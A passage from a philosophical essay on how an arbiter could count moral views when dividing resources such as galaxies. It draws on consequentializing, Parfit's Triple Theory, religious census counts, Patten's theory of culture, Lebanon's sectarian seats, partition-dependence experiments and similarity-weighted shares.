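2. **Give each person a separate ranking.** If all broken promises were equally bad, Abe should break one to stop Bert and Carl from each breaking one. Making Abe's promises more important in everyone's ranking would not help, because Bert would then have to break a promise whenever this let Abe keep one. So Abe's ranking has to treat Abe's broken promises as worse, and Bert's ranking has to do the same for Bert's.
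3. **Set the weights.** The original theory allows no exceptions, so in Abe's ranking one broken promise by Abe must be worse than any number by other people. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, describes the same move for lying, in which people assign infinite disvalue to their own lies.
4. **Let the rankings change over time.** Abe might be able to avoid breaking two promises next week by breaking one today, which the original theory also forbids. Today's ranking therefore has to treat a promise broken today as worse than any number broken later.

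A cruder method works without considering promises. It ranks the outcome of every act that the rival theory permits above the outcomes of the available acts that the theory forbids, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains.

Some theories do not fit this treatment. In *Consequentialize This* (2011), Campbell Brown defines consequentialism as maximising exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, and proves that a theory fits this definition only if it meets three conditions. The same options must be right for everyone who faces the same choice. Every choice must include at least one right option. And if one option is right and another wrong when both are available, the second must never be right while the first is available.

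The promise theory fails the first condition, since Abe and Bert need different rankings. A theory with absolute prohibitions fails the second if people sometimes can't avoid violating one. Brown's example of the third failure is a theory that permits any option with at least 80% as much wellbeing as the best one available. If the options are worth 80, 100 and 120, it permits 100 and 120. If they are worth 60, 80 and 100, it permits 80 and 100. A ranking would have to put 100 above 80 in the first case and equal to it in the second.

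When the copy succeeds, it is unclear whether it is a new theory. Brown imagines hiring someone to paint a red house blue and getting a blue replica instead. The original house is still red, and the promise theory might likewise be unchanged. Brown also offers a reply. If "the good" just means whatever people ought to maximise, the original theory already implies the copy's ranking. Dreier thinks the original and the copy are one theory in two notations, much as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are one temperature.

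Others think this leaves out what a moral theory is for. The essay *Deontology for Consequentialists* supposes that all and only animals with spines have kidneys. A spine would then identify every animal with kidneys, but "having kidneys" still wouldn't mean having a spine. Consequentialists such as Douglas Portmore, who want their copies to improve on the originals, tell theories apart by what ultimately makes an act right according to each theory.

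The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of believers who hold that acts are right because God wills them, and that God wills whatever produces the most pleasure. They agree with utilitarians about every act. But if they became convinced that God wanted people to torture children, they would have to accept that this was right, and the utilitarians would not.

An arbiter could use this test to tell believers from utilitarians, because a discovery about God would make them disagree about what to do. The test would not separate the promise theory from its copy, because no discovery could make the two imply different actions.

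### Which properties matter, and how they weigh

In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) state a theory's reasons precisely by describing the theory in two parts. The first lists which properties of the options matter in each *context*, meaning each situation in which someone has to choose. The second is a *weighing relation*, which specifies which sets of these properties outweigh or tie with which others.

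N(x, K) stands for the relevant properties that option x has in context K. Option x is permissible in K if N(x, K) outweighs or ties with N(y, K) for every available option y. For utilitarians, the relevant properties are amounts of total wellbeing, and a total of 15 outweighs a total of 10.

An option's properties may depend on what else is available. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest may take the medium slice of cake if a larger one is on the table, but not if the medium slice is the largest left. No ranking of the slices gives both verdicts. A theory on which politeness matters can give both, because taking the medium slice is polite in the first case and rude in the second.

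Suppose four groups have to decide whether to settle a galaxy or leave it untouched.

| Group | What matters | How it weighs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservers | Whether the galaxy stays untouched | Untouched beats settled | Leave it |
| Believers | Whether people obey God, who they think commands only that galaxies stay untouched | Obedience beats disobedience | Leave it |
| Reluctant settlers | Whether the galaxy stays untouched, and total wellbeing | Untouched comes first, wellbeing breaks ties | Leave it |
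| Eager settlers | Whether the galaxy stays untouched, and total wellbeing | Wellbeing comes first, untouched breaks ties | Settle it |

The preservers and the believers agree about every possible choice. The reluctant settlers agree with them about this galaxy, but would disagree if every available option involved some settlement. The settlers would then choose the option with the most wellbeing, while the preservers and believers would permit any option. So the number of views the arbiter counts depends on what the arbiter compares.

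| What the arbiter compares | Number of views | Who shares an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on this galaxy | 2 | Preservers, believers and reluctant settlers |
| Verdicts in every possible choice | 3 | Preservers and believers |
| The properties that matter | 3 | Reluctant and eager settlers |
| The properties and how they weigh | 4 | Nobody |

Comparing views only by which properties their holders care about gives strange results. It groups the two kinds of settlers together, although they disagree about the galaxy. It would also give a single entry to people who want as much wellbeing as possible and people who want as little as possible, because total wellbeing is what matters to both.

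The arbiter therefore has to compare the weighing relations too, but the prioritarians have different ones. If the relevant properties are everyone's levels of wellbeing, each value of k gives a different weighing relation, so there are infinitely many views again. The prioritarians share a reason only if reasons are described more loosely than by Dietrich and List's weighing relation, and the arbiter would have to decide how loosely.

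Dietrich and List also sort theories by six broader distinctions, such as whether only consequences matter and whether the same things matter in every context. Six yes-or-no distinctions allow at most 64 classes, and some combinations are impossible, so nobody could lengthen the list by splitting a view into variants. But these classes are too coarse for dividing resources, since people who want the most wellbeing would be in the same class as people who want the least.

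Even the finest comparison depends on how the arbiter describes the properties. Dietrich and List represent egoism in two ways. In the first, the same property matters to everyone, the wellbeing of whoever is choosing. In the second, Annie's wellbeing matters when Annie chooses and Bob's matters when Bob chooses. They treat both as representations of one theory with the same verdicts. But an arbiter who compared what matters to each person would count one view under the first description and a separate view for every egoist under the second.

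The same problem arises when Annie and Bob worship different gods. If each thinks people should worship the true god, they have the same reason and disagree only about which god that is. But if Annie's reason is devotion to her particular deity, Bob doesn't share it. Under the first description, everyone who wants to obey God could share one entry, even if some think God wants the galaxies left alone and others think God wants them filled with cathedrals.

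Dietrich and List accept that people can combine or redefine properties to suit themselves. In the extreme case, an option's only relevant property is being this particular option in this particular context, which reproduces any set of verdicts without explaining them. They suggest admitting only properties that are natural, simple or salient to human beings. An arbiter would need to list the admissible properties before counting any views, and the holders of each view would want a list that split their own view into many.

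### One mountain, three climbers

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit famously argues that the best versions of three rival theories, Kantianism, rule consequentialism and contractualism, agree about which acts are wrong. Baumann's *In Search of the Trinity* (2021) lays out the argument roughly as follows.

1. Kantians should follow the principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws.
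2. Rule consequentialists should follow the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them.
3. Everyone has impartial reasons to want things to go best, and personal reasons never outweigh these. So everyone could rationally will the principles that make things go best, and Parfit argues that these are the only ones everyone could will.
4. Contractualists should follow the principles that nobody could reasonably reject, which Parfit thinks are very probably the same principles again.

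Parfit compares the three schools to people climbing one mountain from different sides. His *Triple Theory* combines them by holding that an act is wrong just when it violates a principle that fits all three descriptions.

The third step is the most vulnerable. The best principles might require some people to give up their lives for strangers, and those people seem to have good reasons to will other principles. Michael Otsuka and Kieran Setiya have challenged Parfit's assumptions about reasons. The contractualist T. M. Scanlon objects that Parfit's Kantianism isn't Kantian, because Kant starts from rationality and derives reasons from it, while Parfit does the reverse.

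Baumann accepts the whole argument for the sake of discussion and asks how many theories it leaves. If there are three, they still disagree about why acts are wrong, and we can't tell from their verdicts which is correct. Baumann thinks this is a serious problem for Parfit, who believed that people should give up a belief if equally good judges reject it and they have no reason to think themselves more likely to be right.

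If only the Triple Theory is left, most of the schools have lost. Parfit says that it is not consequentialist about why people should follow its principles, so it leaves out the reason consequentialists would give. Baumann rejects the idea that each school supplies part of the explanation, because each school's reason already picks out all the principles by itself, and Kantians do not normally think consequentialists have found part of the truth about why an act is wrong.

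An arbiter who compares only verdicts would merge the three theories if Parfit is right. If the list had ten views, including these three, their joint share would fall from 30% to 12.5%.

That merger would be premature, even if the argument is sound. The argument concerns the best version of each theory, and many Kantians and consequentialists hold other versions. It also concerns which acts are wrong, and people who agree about this may still want different things from a galaxy if several uses of it are permissible. But if the holders of all three theories adopted Parfit's versions and wanted the same uses, the arbiter would have to decide whether to give them separate shares because their reasons differ.

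### Shares for uses or for outlooks

If shares exist to let people use resources as they think best, groups that want the same use should not get a larger combined share because their reasons differ. Suppose the only groups are the preservers, the believers and the eager settlers. If the arbiter gives each use an equal share, half the galaxies stay untouched. Giving each reason an equal share raises that to two thirds, and the eager settlers lose a sixth of all galaxies because their opponents have two arguments instead of one. The preservers and believers don't need the second share to resolve a conflict, since every galaxy left alone satisfies both.

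On the other hand, a view might have standing as a way of understanding what matters and why. Believers might be insulted to hear that they have the same moral view as a group of atheists. Dietrich and List also think anyone who takes moral reasons seriously should distinguish theories that reach the same verdicts in different ways.

Reasons also affect what people would do if they learned something new. If the believers lost their faith, they would no longer have a reason to leave galaxies alone, but the preservers would still have one. The arbiter could count two groups separately whenever some possible discovery would divide them, which would still mean comparing what the views prescribe. The earlier suggestion, to compare what views would recommend if everyone agreed on the facts, works badly here because the arbiter would have to settle whether God exists in order to count the groups.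 Preservers and believers would agree if everyone accepted that God commands people to leave galaxies alone, but not if everyone accepted that there is no God.

Counting as a separate outlook seems a better reason to give a view a hearing than to give it a share of the galaxies. A second argument for leaving galaxies alone may persuade people whom the first did not, so it deserves a place in the debate. Hearing it takes very little from the other groups, whereas a second share takes resources from all of them.

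### Rationales on demand

Counting views separately whenever their reasons differ would also make splitting very easy. Kantians hold that an act is right if it shows proper respect for humanity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that utilitarianism becomes a form of Kantianism if someone just adds that an act shows this respect exactly when it produces the most pleasure. The same method works with God's will, or with principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

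Suppose utilitarianism is one of three views on the list. If its supporters register separately as plain, Kantian, religious and contractualist utilitarians, they have four of the six entries, and their share rises from a third to two thirds, even though all four groups would do exactly the same things with a galaxy.

The utilitarians could go further by stacking the reasons. One sect might hold that acts are right because God wills them, that God wills them because they respect humanity, and that they respect humanity because they produce the most pleasure. Another could put humanity first and God second. With three such principles, used in any order or left out, 16 sects are possible, and together they would get 89% of the resources. Portmore's way of telling theories apart would reduce the 16 to four, because it distinguishes theories only by what ultimately makes an act right, not by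 the rationale behind that. But the utilitarians could still look for more principles to put at the top.

Baumann's *Going Algorithmic* points out that the new principle has to be vague enough to fit the old verdicts. Nobody could rebuild utilitarianism on the principle that acts are right because they benefit God's chosen people, since utilitarianism sometimes requires those people to suffer for others. An arbiter could therefore refuse to count vague principles, but respect for humanity and obedience to God are among the vaguest, and many people sincerely live by them.

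A determined sect could copy a theory's verdicts without basing them on a grand principle. Benjamin Sachs suggests copying a consequentialist theory as a list of commandments, one for each verdict. Shelly Kagan dismissed a similar idea as a shopping list. Baumann describes a more respectable version, which replaces the commandments with a few general duties that can outweigh each other, then adjusts which duty takes priority in each case until the verdicts match. W. D. Ross proposed duties of this kind in 1930, so the copy would look like a familiar sort of moral theory.

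Sects that differ only in their reasons would be harder to expose than the ones that disagreed about what colour to paint the moons, because they would never have to act differently from one another to keep up the pretence. The arbiter could ask the religious utilitarians what they would do if God willed something else, but they could lie without giving anything up. Better evidence might be whether anyone had lived by the rationale before there was a share to gain from it.

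## Counting communities of believers

The arbiter could look for communities instead of doctrines to find out whether people lived by a view before they could gain from it. A church with schools, buildings and several generations of members is much harder to fake than a new rationale for utilitarianism. Demographers already count religious communities, so the arbiter would have figures to start from, but the counts range from seven to about 50,000.

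### Seven religions or 50,000 churches

Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025) draws on more than 2,700 censuses, surveys and other sources, and sorts everyone into seven categories. In 2020 Christians made up 28.8% of the world's population, Muslims 25.6%, people with no religion 24.2%, Hindus 14.9%, Buddhists 4.1% and Jews 0.2%. The seventh category, which includes Sikhs, Baha'is, Daoists and Wiccans, made up the remaining 2.2%.

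The Center for the Study of Global Christianity, at an evangelical seminary in the United States, divides Christians much more finely. Its *Status of Global Christianity, 2025, in the Context of 1900–2050* puts the number of denominations at 50,000, up from 2,000 in 1900, and projects 64,000 by 2050. The third edition of the centre's *World Christian Encyclopedia* covers 45,000 denominations, according to GetReligion's *Here's almost everything you ever wanted to know about every religion everywhere*.

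The World Christian Database's *Glossary* (2025) defines a denomination roughly as an organised group of congregations that share a name and regard themselves as a separate, autonomous church. For statistical purposes, a denomination always belongs to a single country. The Catholic Church therefore counts as 236 denominations, although the glossary acknowledges that it is one organisation. This rule suits a database that compiles its figures by country, but if a country split in two, the Catholic Church would probably gain a denomination even if its membership stayed the same.

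If every denomination got an equal share, Catholics would get less than 0.5% of the total, even when listed as 236 denominations, although they are about half of all church members. Catholic denominations average 5.4 million members each, while the others average about 25,000.

The arbiter could also use the database's 18 broad categories, which are 16 kinds of religion plus agnostics and atheists. The table shows what three large groups would receive under equal shares with different counts, with Pew's population shares for comparison.

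| What the arbiter counts | Entries | Christians | Muslims | People with no religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Pew's estimates for 2020) | – | 28.8% | 25.6% | 24.2% |
| Pew's seven categories | 7 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| The database's 18 categories | 18 | 5.6% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| The same, with Catholics, Protestants, Orthodox and independent Christians separate | 21 | 19.0% | 4.8% | 9.5% |
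| The same, with every Christian denomination separate | 50,017 | 99.97% | 0.002% | 0.004% |

The last row is unfair to Muslims, who have branches and schools of their own. The arbiter could try to divide every religion equally finely, but it is hard to say which divisions are equivalent. For example, the division between Sunnis and Shi'ites might correspond to the one between Catholics and Protestants, or to the one between Lutherans and Methodists.

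The sources also disagree about who has a religion. Pew counts 1.9 billion people without one in 2020, while the Center for the Study of Global Christianity counts only 907 million in 2025. Much of the difference probably comes from China. Pew uses a survey question about formal religious identity and classes 1.3 billion people there as unaffiliated, while the Center has a separate category for 448 million followers of Chinese folk religion. Headcounts also change with new data. In October 2026 the World Christian Database lowered its estimate of the Christian share of the world's population in 2025 from 32.2% to 30.9%, or by about 100 million people. Such corrections would at least not affect equal shares.

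In *World Christianity*, Zurlo attributes much of the growth in denominations to splits among Protestants, the rise of Pentecostalism and the founding of indigenous churches around the world. This happened without anyone competing for galaxies, so a list of communities can evidently grow very long even if nobody splits to gain a larger share. Such a list would also represent moral views poorly, because two churches may separate over who can appoint a bishop and still want the same things done with a galaxy, while members of a single church may want very different things.

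### Shared upbringing instead of shared beliefs

Political theorists have a similar problem with cultures. Multiculturalists want states to respect and sometimes protect minority cultures, so they need to tell one culture from another, and a changing culture from one that is dying out. Patten's *Rethinking Culture* (2011) describes a dilemma that critics have raised against multiculturalists.

If a culture is a set of beliefs and values that all its members hold and nobody else does, hardly any group has one, because members disagree with each other and agree with outsiders about many things. Such a culture would also cease to exist whenever its members changed their minds, and protecting it could mean oppressing dissenters. A looser test would require people to hold some minimum number of beliefs from a long list, but a high minimum excludes many members and a low one lets in outsiders.

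But if a culture can contain every kind of disagreement, the whole world might count as a single culture. The same dilemma applies to a moral tradition such as Christianity, since there is probably nothing about how galaxies should be used that all Christians believe and everyone else denies.

According to Patten, people share a culture to the extent that the same institutions and practices shaped them, and different ones shaped other people. These influences include families, schools, workplaces, the media and language. People who grow up with the same influences may embrace what they were taught, ignore it or rebel against it, and still share a culture. Patten compares this to the way many biologists define a species, as a population that has bred separately from others, whatever traits its members have.

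On this account, a culture continues as long as its members control the upbringing of a new generation or of other newcomers. They control a school, for example, if they make up most of the teachers and decision-makers, or if many of the pupils come from their families. French-speaking Quebec transformed its values and institutions in the 1950s and 1960s, but its culture continued because French-speaking Quebecers still raised and taught the next generation.

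Patten contrasts this with the case of Misael, a skilled archer from the Machiguenga people of the Peruvian Amazon. Misael moved his family to a river port because it had a better school. His children will learn Spanish, have teachers from outside their community and perhaps marry outsiders. Nobody forced him to leave, but if enough families do the same, Machiguenga culture will disappear.

The account also allows for splitting. By 1800, French culture and French-Canadian culture were two cultures, though both continued the French culture of 1600. An arbiter could accept such a split as real without finding any belief that everyone on one side held and everyone on the other rejected.

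William James Booth, another political theorist, objected that this reasoning is circular, because we must already know which people and institutions belong to a culture to tell whether its members still control the upbringing of the young. Patten (2013), in *Cultural Preservation and Liberal Values*, replies that sharing a culture consists of being formed together, so we don't need to know first who belongs. A Somali family that moves to the United States becomes culturally American through its schools, jobs and television, even if nobody thought of the family as American beforehand.

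This seems to meet the objection about who belongs to a culture, but it leaves open how separate two upbringings must be before they produce two cultures. A person can be Western, American, Californian and northern Californian at once, and every family shapes its children in its own way.

Patten gives three reasons why the number of cultures is limited. Families and local institutions often pass on influences from the wider society. Institutions can also treat groups differently without creating two cultures, as when the same schools prepare boys and girls for different roles. And an influence has to be strong enough to matter morally, so the number of cultures depends partly on "the questions that we, the inquirers, find it important to answer".

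That flexibility does little harm when a government is deciding whether a minority needs its own schools, because the government can consider one group at a time. The arbiter has to count all the groups, and could not set the threshold in Patten's way without first knowing what the shares were for.

### Converts, reformers and new ideas

Patten, who developed the account further in the 2014 book *Equal Recognition*, meant it for cultures, not moral views. But an arbiter could use it to give one entry to each group of people whose moral outlook comes from a shared and separate upbringing.

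Under this test, people could improve their moral beliefs without risking their share. The Mormon Church, for example, would have kept its entry when it gave up polygamy, because Mormons went on raising their children as Mormons. But a share could also pass to descendants who wanted the opposite of what their ancestors had wanted, and the arbiter would still treat the two views as the same.

Converts are harder to place. Pew's surveys of adults under 55 suggest that 3.1 people have left Christianity for every person who has joined it, and most of those who left now have no religion. Many of them grew up in Christian families, and leaving a church does not erase the effects of that upbringing. On Patten's account, people can be members of a culture even if they feel totally alienated from it. That is reasonable for cultures, but the holders of a moral view are the people who accept it. Someone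 raised as a Catholic who now wants to fill the galaxies with bliss would gain nothing from a share given to Catholicism.

When converts join a community, its members can form them again, as happened with the Somali family. People who change their minds alone, after reading a book, have no new community to belong to. This problem especially affects philosophical theories. Many utilitarians and prioritarians studied ethics in the same university departments, so the arbiter might give them one shared entry, or none, although they disagree about how to use resources. Annie and Bob would probably get separate entries if their congregations ran separate schools.

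A view invented yesterday would get no share, because nobody has grown up with it. This would exclude the sects that disagree only about what colour to paint the moons, and the utilitarians who adopted a religious rationale when the arbiter opened the register. Patten thinks a new culture emerges once a group starts to experience strong formative influences that outsiders do not. A movement that wanted a second entry would therefore have to run separate institutions, perhaps for a generation. That would be slow and expensive, but a rich movement with enough warning could do it.

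A sincere newcomer would face the same delay, and the galaxies may be divided only once. This test excludes the correct moral view if nobody has thought of it yet, or if a few people first reached it last year.

Patten's reasons for valuing cultures also give limited support to equal shares. One is that people whose culture disappears may lack good options in the culture that replaces it, or lose particular practices they care about. Another is that people are attached to their culture for its own sake. Both are good reasons to give a community enough to carry on. That amount might be a planet or less for most communities, and it would not depend on how many others there were.

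### Asking people what they are

The arbiter could avoid judging anyone's upbringing by asking people which view they hold. Pew Research Center measures religion this way. It counts people who call themselves Christians as Christians whether or not they hold orthodox beliefs or go to church, and it counts people who say they have no religion as unaffiliated even if they attend services.

Self-identification settles who belongs to each entry, but not which entries should exist. Depending on the survey, a Southern Baptist might appear as a Christian, a Protestant, a Baptist or a Southern Baptist. Pew's researchers put all four answers in the same category, and they don't count a move from Catholicism to Protestantism as a change of religion. If the arbiter instead gave a share to every answer people wrote in, anyone could add a view to the count by naming it.

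People's answers also depend on what they stand to gain or lose. India reserves some caste-based benefits for Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists, so some Christians from the castes concerned may call themselves Hindus in the census. Pew once assumed that 10% of India's Christians did this, but no longer adjusts for it because the true figure is uncertain and may be changing. In Iran's census, more than 99% of residents identify as Muslim. Anonymous online surveys by the research group GAMAAN find that a considerable share do not, and that surprisingly many identify as Zoroastrian. Some scholars wonder whether discontented Iranians were using the surveys to try out another identity.

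Equal shares would give people a much stronger reason to misreport their beliefs. If each of Pew's seven categories got a seventh of all resources, the world's 14.8 million Jews would have about 155 times as much per person as its 2.3 billion Christians. Suppose the members of each category voted on how to use their share. If 1% of Christians declared themselves Jews, the 23 million newcomers could outvote the original members. The followers of a small view could lose control of their share this way even if no one added an entry to the list.

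A community could protect itself by deciding who may join. Israel's population register, for example, counts people as Jewish only if they have a Jewish mother or have undergone a conversion the authorities recognise. But the register leaves out some Israelis who identify as Jewish by religion, and may include others who do not.

### Lebanon's recognised sects

Counting only officially recognised groups lets a government decide which communities are included. Lebanon recognises eighteen religious groups and reserves seats in parliament for most of them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2015) gives the following division of the 128 seats.

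| Christian groups | Seats | Muslim groups | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maronite | 34 | Sunni | 27 |
| Greek Orthodox | 14 | Shi'ite | 27 |
| Greek Catholic | 8 | Druze | 8 |
| Armenian Orthodox | 5 | Alawite | 2 |
| Armenian Catholic | 1 | | |
| Evangelical | 1 | | |
| Minorities | 1 | | |
| **Total** | **64** | **Total** | **64** |

IFES's *The Lebanese Electoral System* explains that the seat for minorities represents six small Christian groups together. Two other groups are officially recognised but have no seat, and their members cannot be elected. Followers of religions that the state does not recognise cannot be elected either.

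Lebanon therefore has a version of the two-stage rule from the discussion of clones. It gives Christians and Muslims half the seats each, then divides each half unequally among their sects. If the Maronites split, Christians would still have 64 seats. If all sixteen groups with some representation had equal shares, the twelve Christian groups would have 96 seats and the four Muslim groups would have 32.

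This arrangement depends on agreement about which sects belong to which family. Lebanon counts the Druze among its Muslim groups, while Israel's official statistics list them separately. If Lebanon made the Druze a separate family with an equal share, the Christian and Muslim shares would each fall from a half to a third.

According to the US State Department's *2018 Report on International Religious Freedom*, a new religious group seeking recognition in Lebanon must submit its doctrine and moral principles to the cabinet, which considers whether they fit the constitution and the government's perception of popular values. The group can instead become an affiliate of a recognised group, but it then gets no separate recognition. Groups with unpopular views would find a test based on popular values especially hard to pass.

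Recognition helps an arbiter because anyone can check the list of recognised groups, and nobody can lengthen it just by rewording a creed. But a list that is hard to manipulate can also be hard to correct. *A difficult balancing act*, a page from Germany's development ministry (BMZ), says that Lebanon still allocates political and administrative posts using a 1932 census. The equal division of parliament between Christians and Muslims dates from constitutional changes in 1990, at the end of a civil war. According to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Legislative Branch Reform*, these changes added nine seats, all for Muslims. Groups can also keep their recognition after nearly all their members have gone. Lebanon's Jewish community, which the state has recognised since 1926, had about 60 members in the early 2000s.

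Governments can recognise non-religious groups too. Belgium recognises organised secular humanism alongside several faiths, so people who reject religion can have an official body. But a government needs an organisation to deal with, and most of the 1.9 billion people whom Pew classes as unaffiliated probably don't belong to one. Their moral views also differ too much for a single humanist body to represent them all.

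People with rare views have even less chance of being recognised. A view held by one person in a million has about 8,000 holders worldwide. They might live in a hundred countries and never have met, with no school or congregation and too few people in any one place to apply to a government for recognition. A count of communities would leave them out, even if they had all held the view sincerely for decades.

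## Giving similar views less weight

When the arbiter must count two similar views as either one view or two, a single borderline ruling can move a large part of all resources. The arbiter could avoid such rulings by listing similar views separately but giving each a smaller share. One way is to sort views into families and divide the resources first among the families, then within each. Another is to measure how similar each pair of views is and use the results to calculate the shares.

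### Families of views

Suppose the list contains three Christian views, two Muslim views and utilitarianism. Every row of the table divides the resources equally at each stage.

| How the arbiter divides | Utilitarianism | Each Christian view | Each Muslim view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among all six views | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Among Christians, Muslims and utilitarians, then within each group | 33.3% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
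| Between theist and secular views, then within each group | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Between theist and secular views, then by religion, then within each religion | 50% | 8.3% | 12.5% |

Utilitarianism can get a sixth, a third or half of the resources, depending on how the arbiter groups the other views. The arbiter could also group views by what they would do rather than by religion. Suppose the utilitarians, one Christian view and one Muslim view want to settle the galaxies, and the other three views want to leave them alone. Utilitarianism would then get a third of one half, which is again a sixth.

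Grouping views into families does limit the harm from splitting. If the arbiter groups views by religion and one of the Christian views splits in two, utilitarianism keeps its third. The two new views together get 16.7%, up from the original view's 11.1%, and the whole increase comes from the other two Christian views.

But the same Christian view would get a larger share, 25%, if its supporters convinced the arbiter that it was a separate, fourth family. Utilitarianism's share would then fall from a third to 25%, so utilitarians would want the arbiter to believe that Christianity and Islam are much the same. People would argue about the number of families instead of the number of views, and each ruling would affect larger shares.

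### How the list affects what seems fair

The arbiter might ask the public which division looks fairest. Unfortunately, people's answers depend heavily on how somebody has grouped the options.

In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) demonstrated this partition dependence in several experiments. In one, which was very like the problem of the six views, participants divided hypothetical donations among one international charity fund and four local ones. The international fund got 21% on average when all five funds were on one list, and 55% when the four local funds were grouped under a single "local" heading. Equal division would have given it 20% and 50%, so people came close to following an equal-share rule with whichever list they had.

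In another experiment, graduate students advised their university on how to divide financial aid among applicants from six income brackets. One group saw five brackets for incomes up to $75,000 and one for everything above. The other saw one bracket up to $75,000 and five above it. The researchers told both groups that the brackets were arbitrary. The first group gave 95.9% of the aid to families with incomes up to $75,000, and the second gave them 47.7%. An even split across brackets would have given these families 83% in the first group and 17% in the second. Both groups therefore favoured poorer families, but the change in brackets still shifted these families' share by about 48 percentage points.

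These figures come from *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* (Xing, Williams and colleagues, 2020), which repeated the financial aid experiment at Wesleyan University. The researchers thought the effect might be weaker there, because the university had recently begun considering applicants' finances in admissions and many people on campus had strong opinions about aid. But with 121 participants the results were almost the same, at 94.7% and 49.4%. Participants who received financial aid were no less susceptible. In a second experiment, 98 people saw both sets of brackets and used the last digit of their student number to determine which to fill in. They still showed clear partition dependence, although they could see that the other set was just as good.

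Other replications suggest that the effect is real but the original studies may have overstated it. Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, tested 607 Americans online and found an effect about 60% as large as the original in the financial aid task and a third as large in the charity task. The charity task may also have confused some people. In PCI Registered Reports' *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022), one reviewer warned that participants might not realise that their second set of percentages divided only the local funds' portion. Zax, Bass and colleagues found no clear effect in three experiments in which 300 people chose sweets from bowls.

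People may not correct for grouping even when they know how large the groups are. Bogard, West and Fox (2026), in *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality*, asked 165 Americans how the country's wealth should ideally be distributed. Participants who divided it among five equal fifths of the population gave the richest fifth 27%. Those who saw the richest fifth as three separate groups gave it 48% in total. In a later experiment, participants judged the fairness of an existing distribution, and the grouping affected their judgments much less if they saw the average wealth per percentile of the population instead of each group's total. This conserved weight worked because the researchers knew how many people were in each group, which the equal-share rule deliberately ignores.

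Grouping can affect which view people say they hold. In *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein had 299 people choose a charity from a list of six. When the three animal charities had separate lines and the three environmental ones shared a line, 85% chose an animal charity, compared with 53% when the animal charities shared a line. Across four kinds of choice, separate listing raised the share of people who chose an option by an average of 36 percentage points. Their later studies suggest that people treat separate listing as a sign that an option is popular. More people might therefore say they hold a Christian view if an arbiter listed several Christian views by name and put every secular philosophy on one line.

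The same problem arises for one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people estimating probabilities tend to start by giving each listed event an equal probability and then adjust too little. For example, someone estimating the chance that Sunday will be next week's hottest day might start from one half if they consider only whether or not it will be Sunday, or from one seventh if they consider all seven days. According to FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, a 2025 replication of related experiments mostly succeeded, though with weaker effects. Splitting a theory may well change the total credence that people report for it, even though it should not.

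So if equal shares for three religious families look fair, this is weak evidence that three is the right number, because equal shares for two or six families might have looked just as fair.

### Weights from similarity

The arbiter could do without families by using a *similarity matrix*, Z. This is a table with one row and one column for each view, in which each entry measures how similar two views are, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The arbiter then looks for a list of weights, w, that solves the equation

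Zw = 1

The 1 stands for a column of ones, so there is one equation for each view. In the equation for a given view, every view's weight is multiplied by its similarity to the given view, and the results must add up to 1. A view's share of the resources is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

Mathematicians call that sum the *magnitude*, and it works as a count of views that allows for overlap. Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold used similarity matrices to measure biodiversity, so that a forest with ten closely related species counts as less diverse than one with ten very different species.

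Suppose two views are 0.9 similar and a third has nothing in common with either. The similar views have the same weight, u, which satisfies u + 0.9u = 1. This makes u about 0.53, while the third view has a weight of 1. The magnitude is 2.05, so the three views count as slightly more than two distinct ones. The similar views together get about 51% of the resources and the third gets 49%. Under a plain count, they would get 67% and 33%.

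A small change in how similar two views are changes their shares only slightly. In this example, the joint share of the pair is 2/(3 + s), where s is their similarity. It falls smoothly from two thirds when they have nothing in common to half when they are identical. Similarity also doesn't need to be transitive, so the arbiter never has to divide a series of views, each similar to the next, into separate groups.

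Similarity weights also greatly reduce the share a family of views can gain by splitting. Under the equal-share rule, a family that began as one of three unrelated views raised its share from 33% to 83% by splitting into ten entries. If the ten entries are all 0.9 similar to each other, similarity weights give the family only about 35%, and no number of such entries would bring it to 36%. Merging also loses less share. Under the equal-share rule, four churches on a list of ten views dropped from 40% to 14% by settling their differences. With similarity weights, they would have had only 15% before merging if they were 0.9 similar to each other and unlike the other six views.

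### The cost of being in the middle

These weights are hard on moderates. Suppose a moderate view is 0.9 similar to each of two more extreme views, which are 0.81 similar to each other. If each extreme view has weight a and the moderate has weight m, the equations are:

- for an extreme view, a + 0.81a + 0.9m = 1
- for the moderate view, 0.9a + 0.9a + m = 1

The solution is a ≈ 0.526 and m ≈ 0.053, so the extremes get about 48% each and the moderate view gets about 5%. If the moderate view were even closer to the extremes, with a similarity of 0.99 to each, and the extremes had a similarity of 0.9801 to each other, the moderate view would get only 0.5%.

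Y, the middle group of the three utilitarian groups that disagreed about calm and excitement, does even worse. Suppose the arbiter measures how similar two groups are by how good each thinks the other's galaxies are, which was 92% for neighbours and 84% for X and Z. Then X and Z each get half the resources and Y gets nothing. In other cases, the equations can give a moderate view a negative weight, which the arbiter would presumably have to treat as zero.

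Suppose that similarity measures how much one group values another's use of resources, and that twice the resources are twice as good. The equations then make every group equally satisfied, counting the value it gets from everyone's share. In this example, each of the three groups gets 92% of the value it would get from owning everything. Y already gets that much from the other two groups' shares, which explains the harsh result that it receives no resources of its own.

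But equal satisfaction is not obviously better here than equal shares. If each group had a third of the resources, Y would get about 95% of what it wanted, and X and Z would still get 92%. Taking away Y's third would make Y worse off without making X or Z better off.

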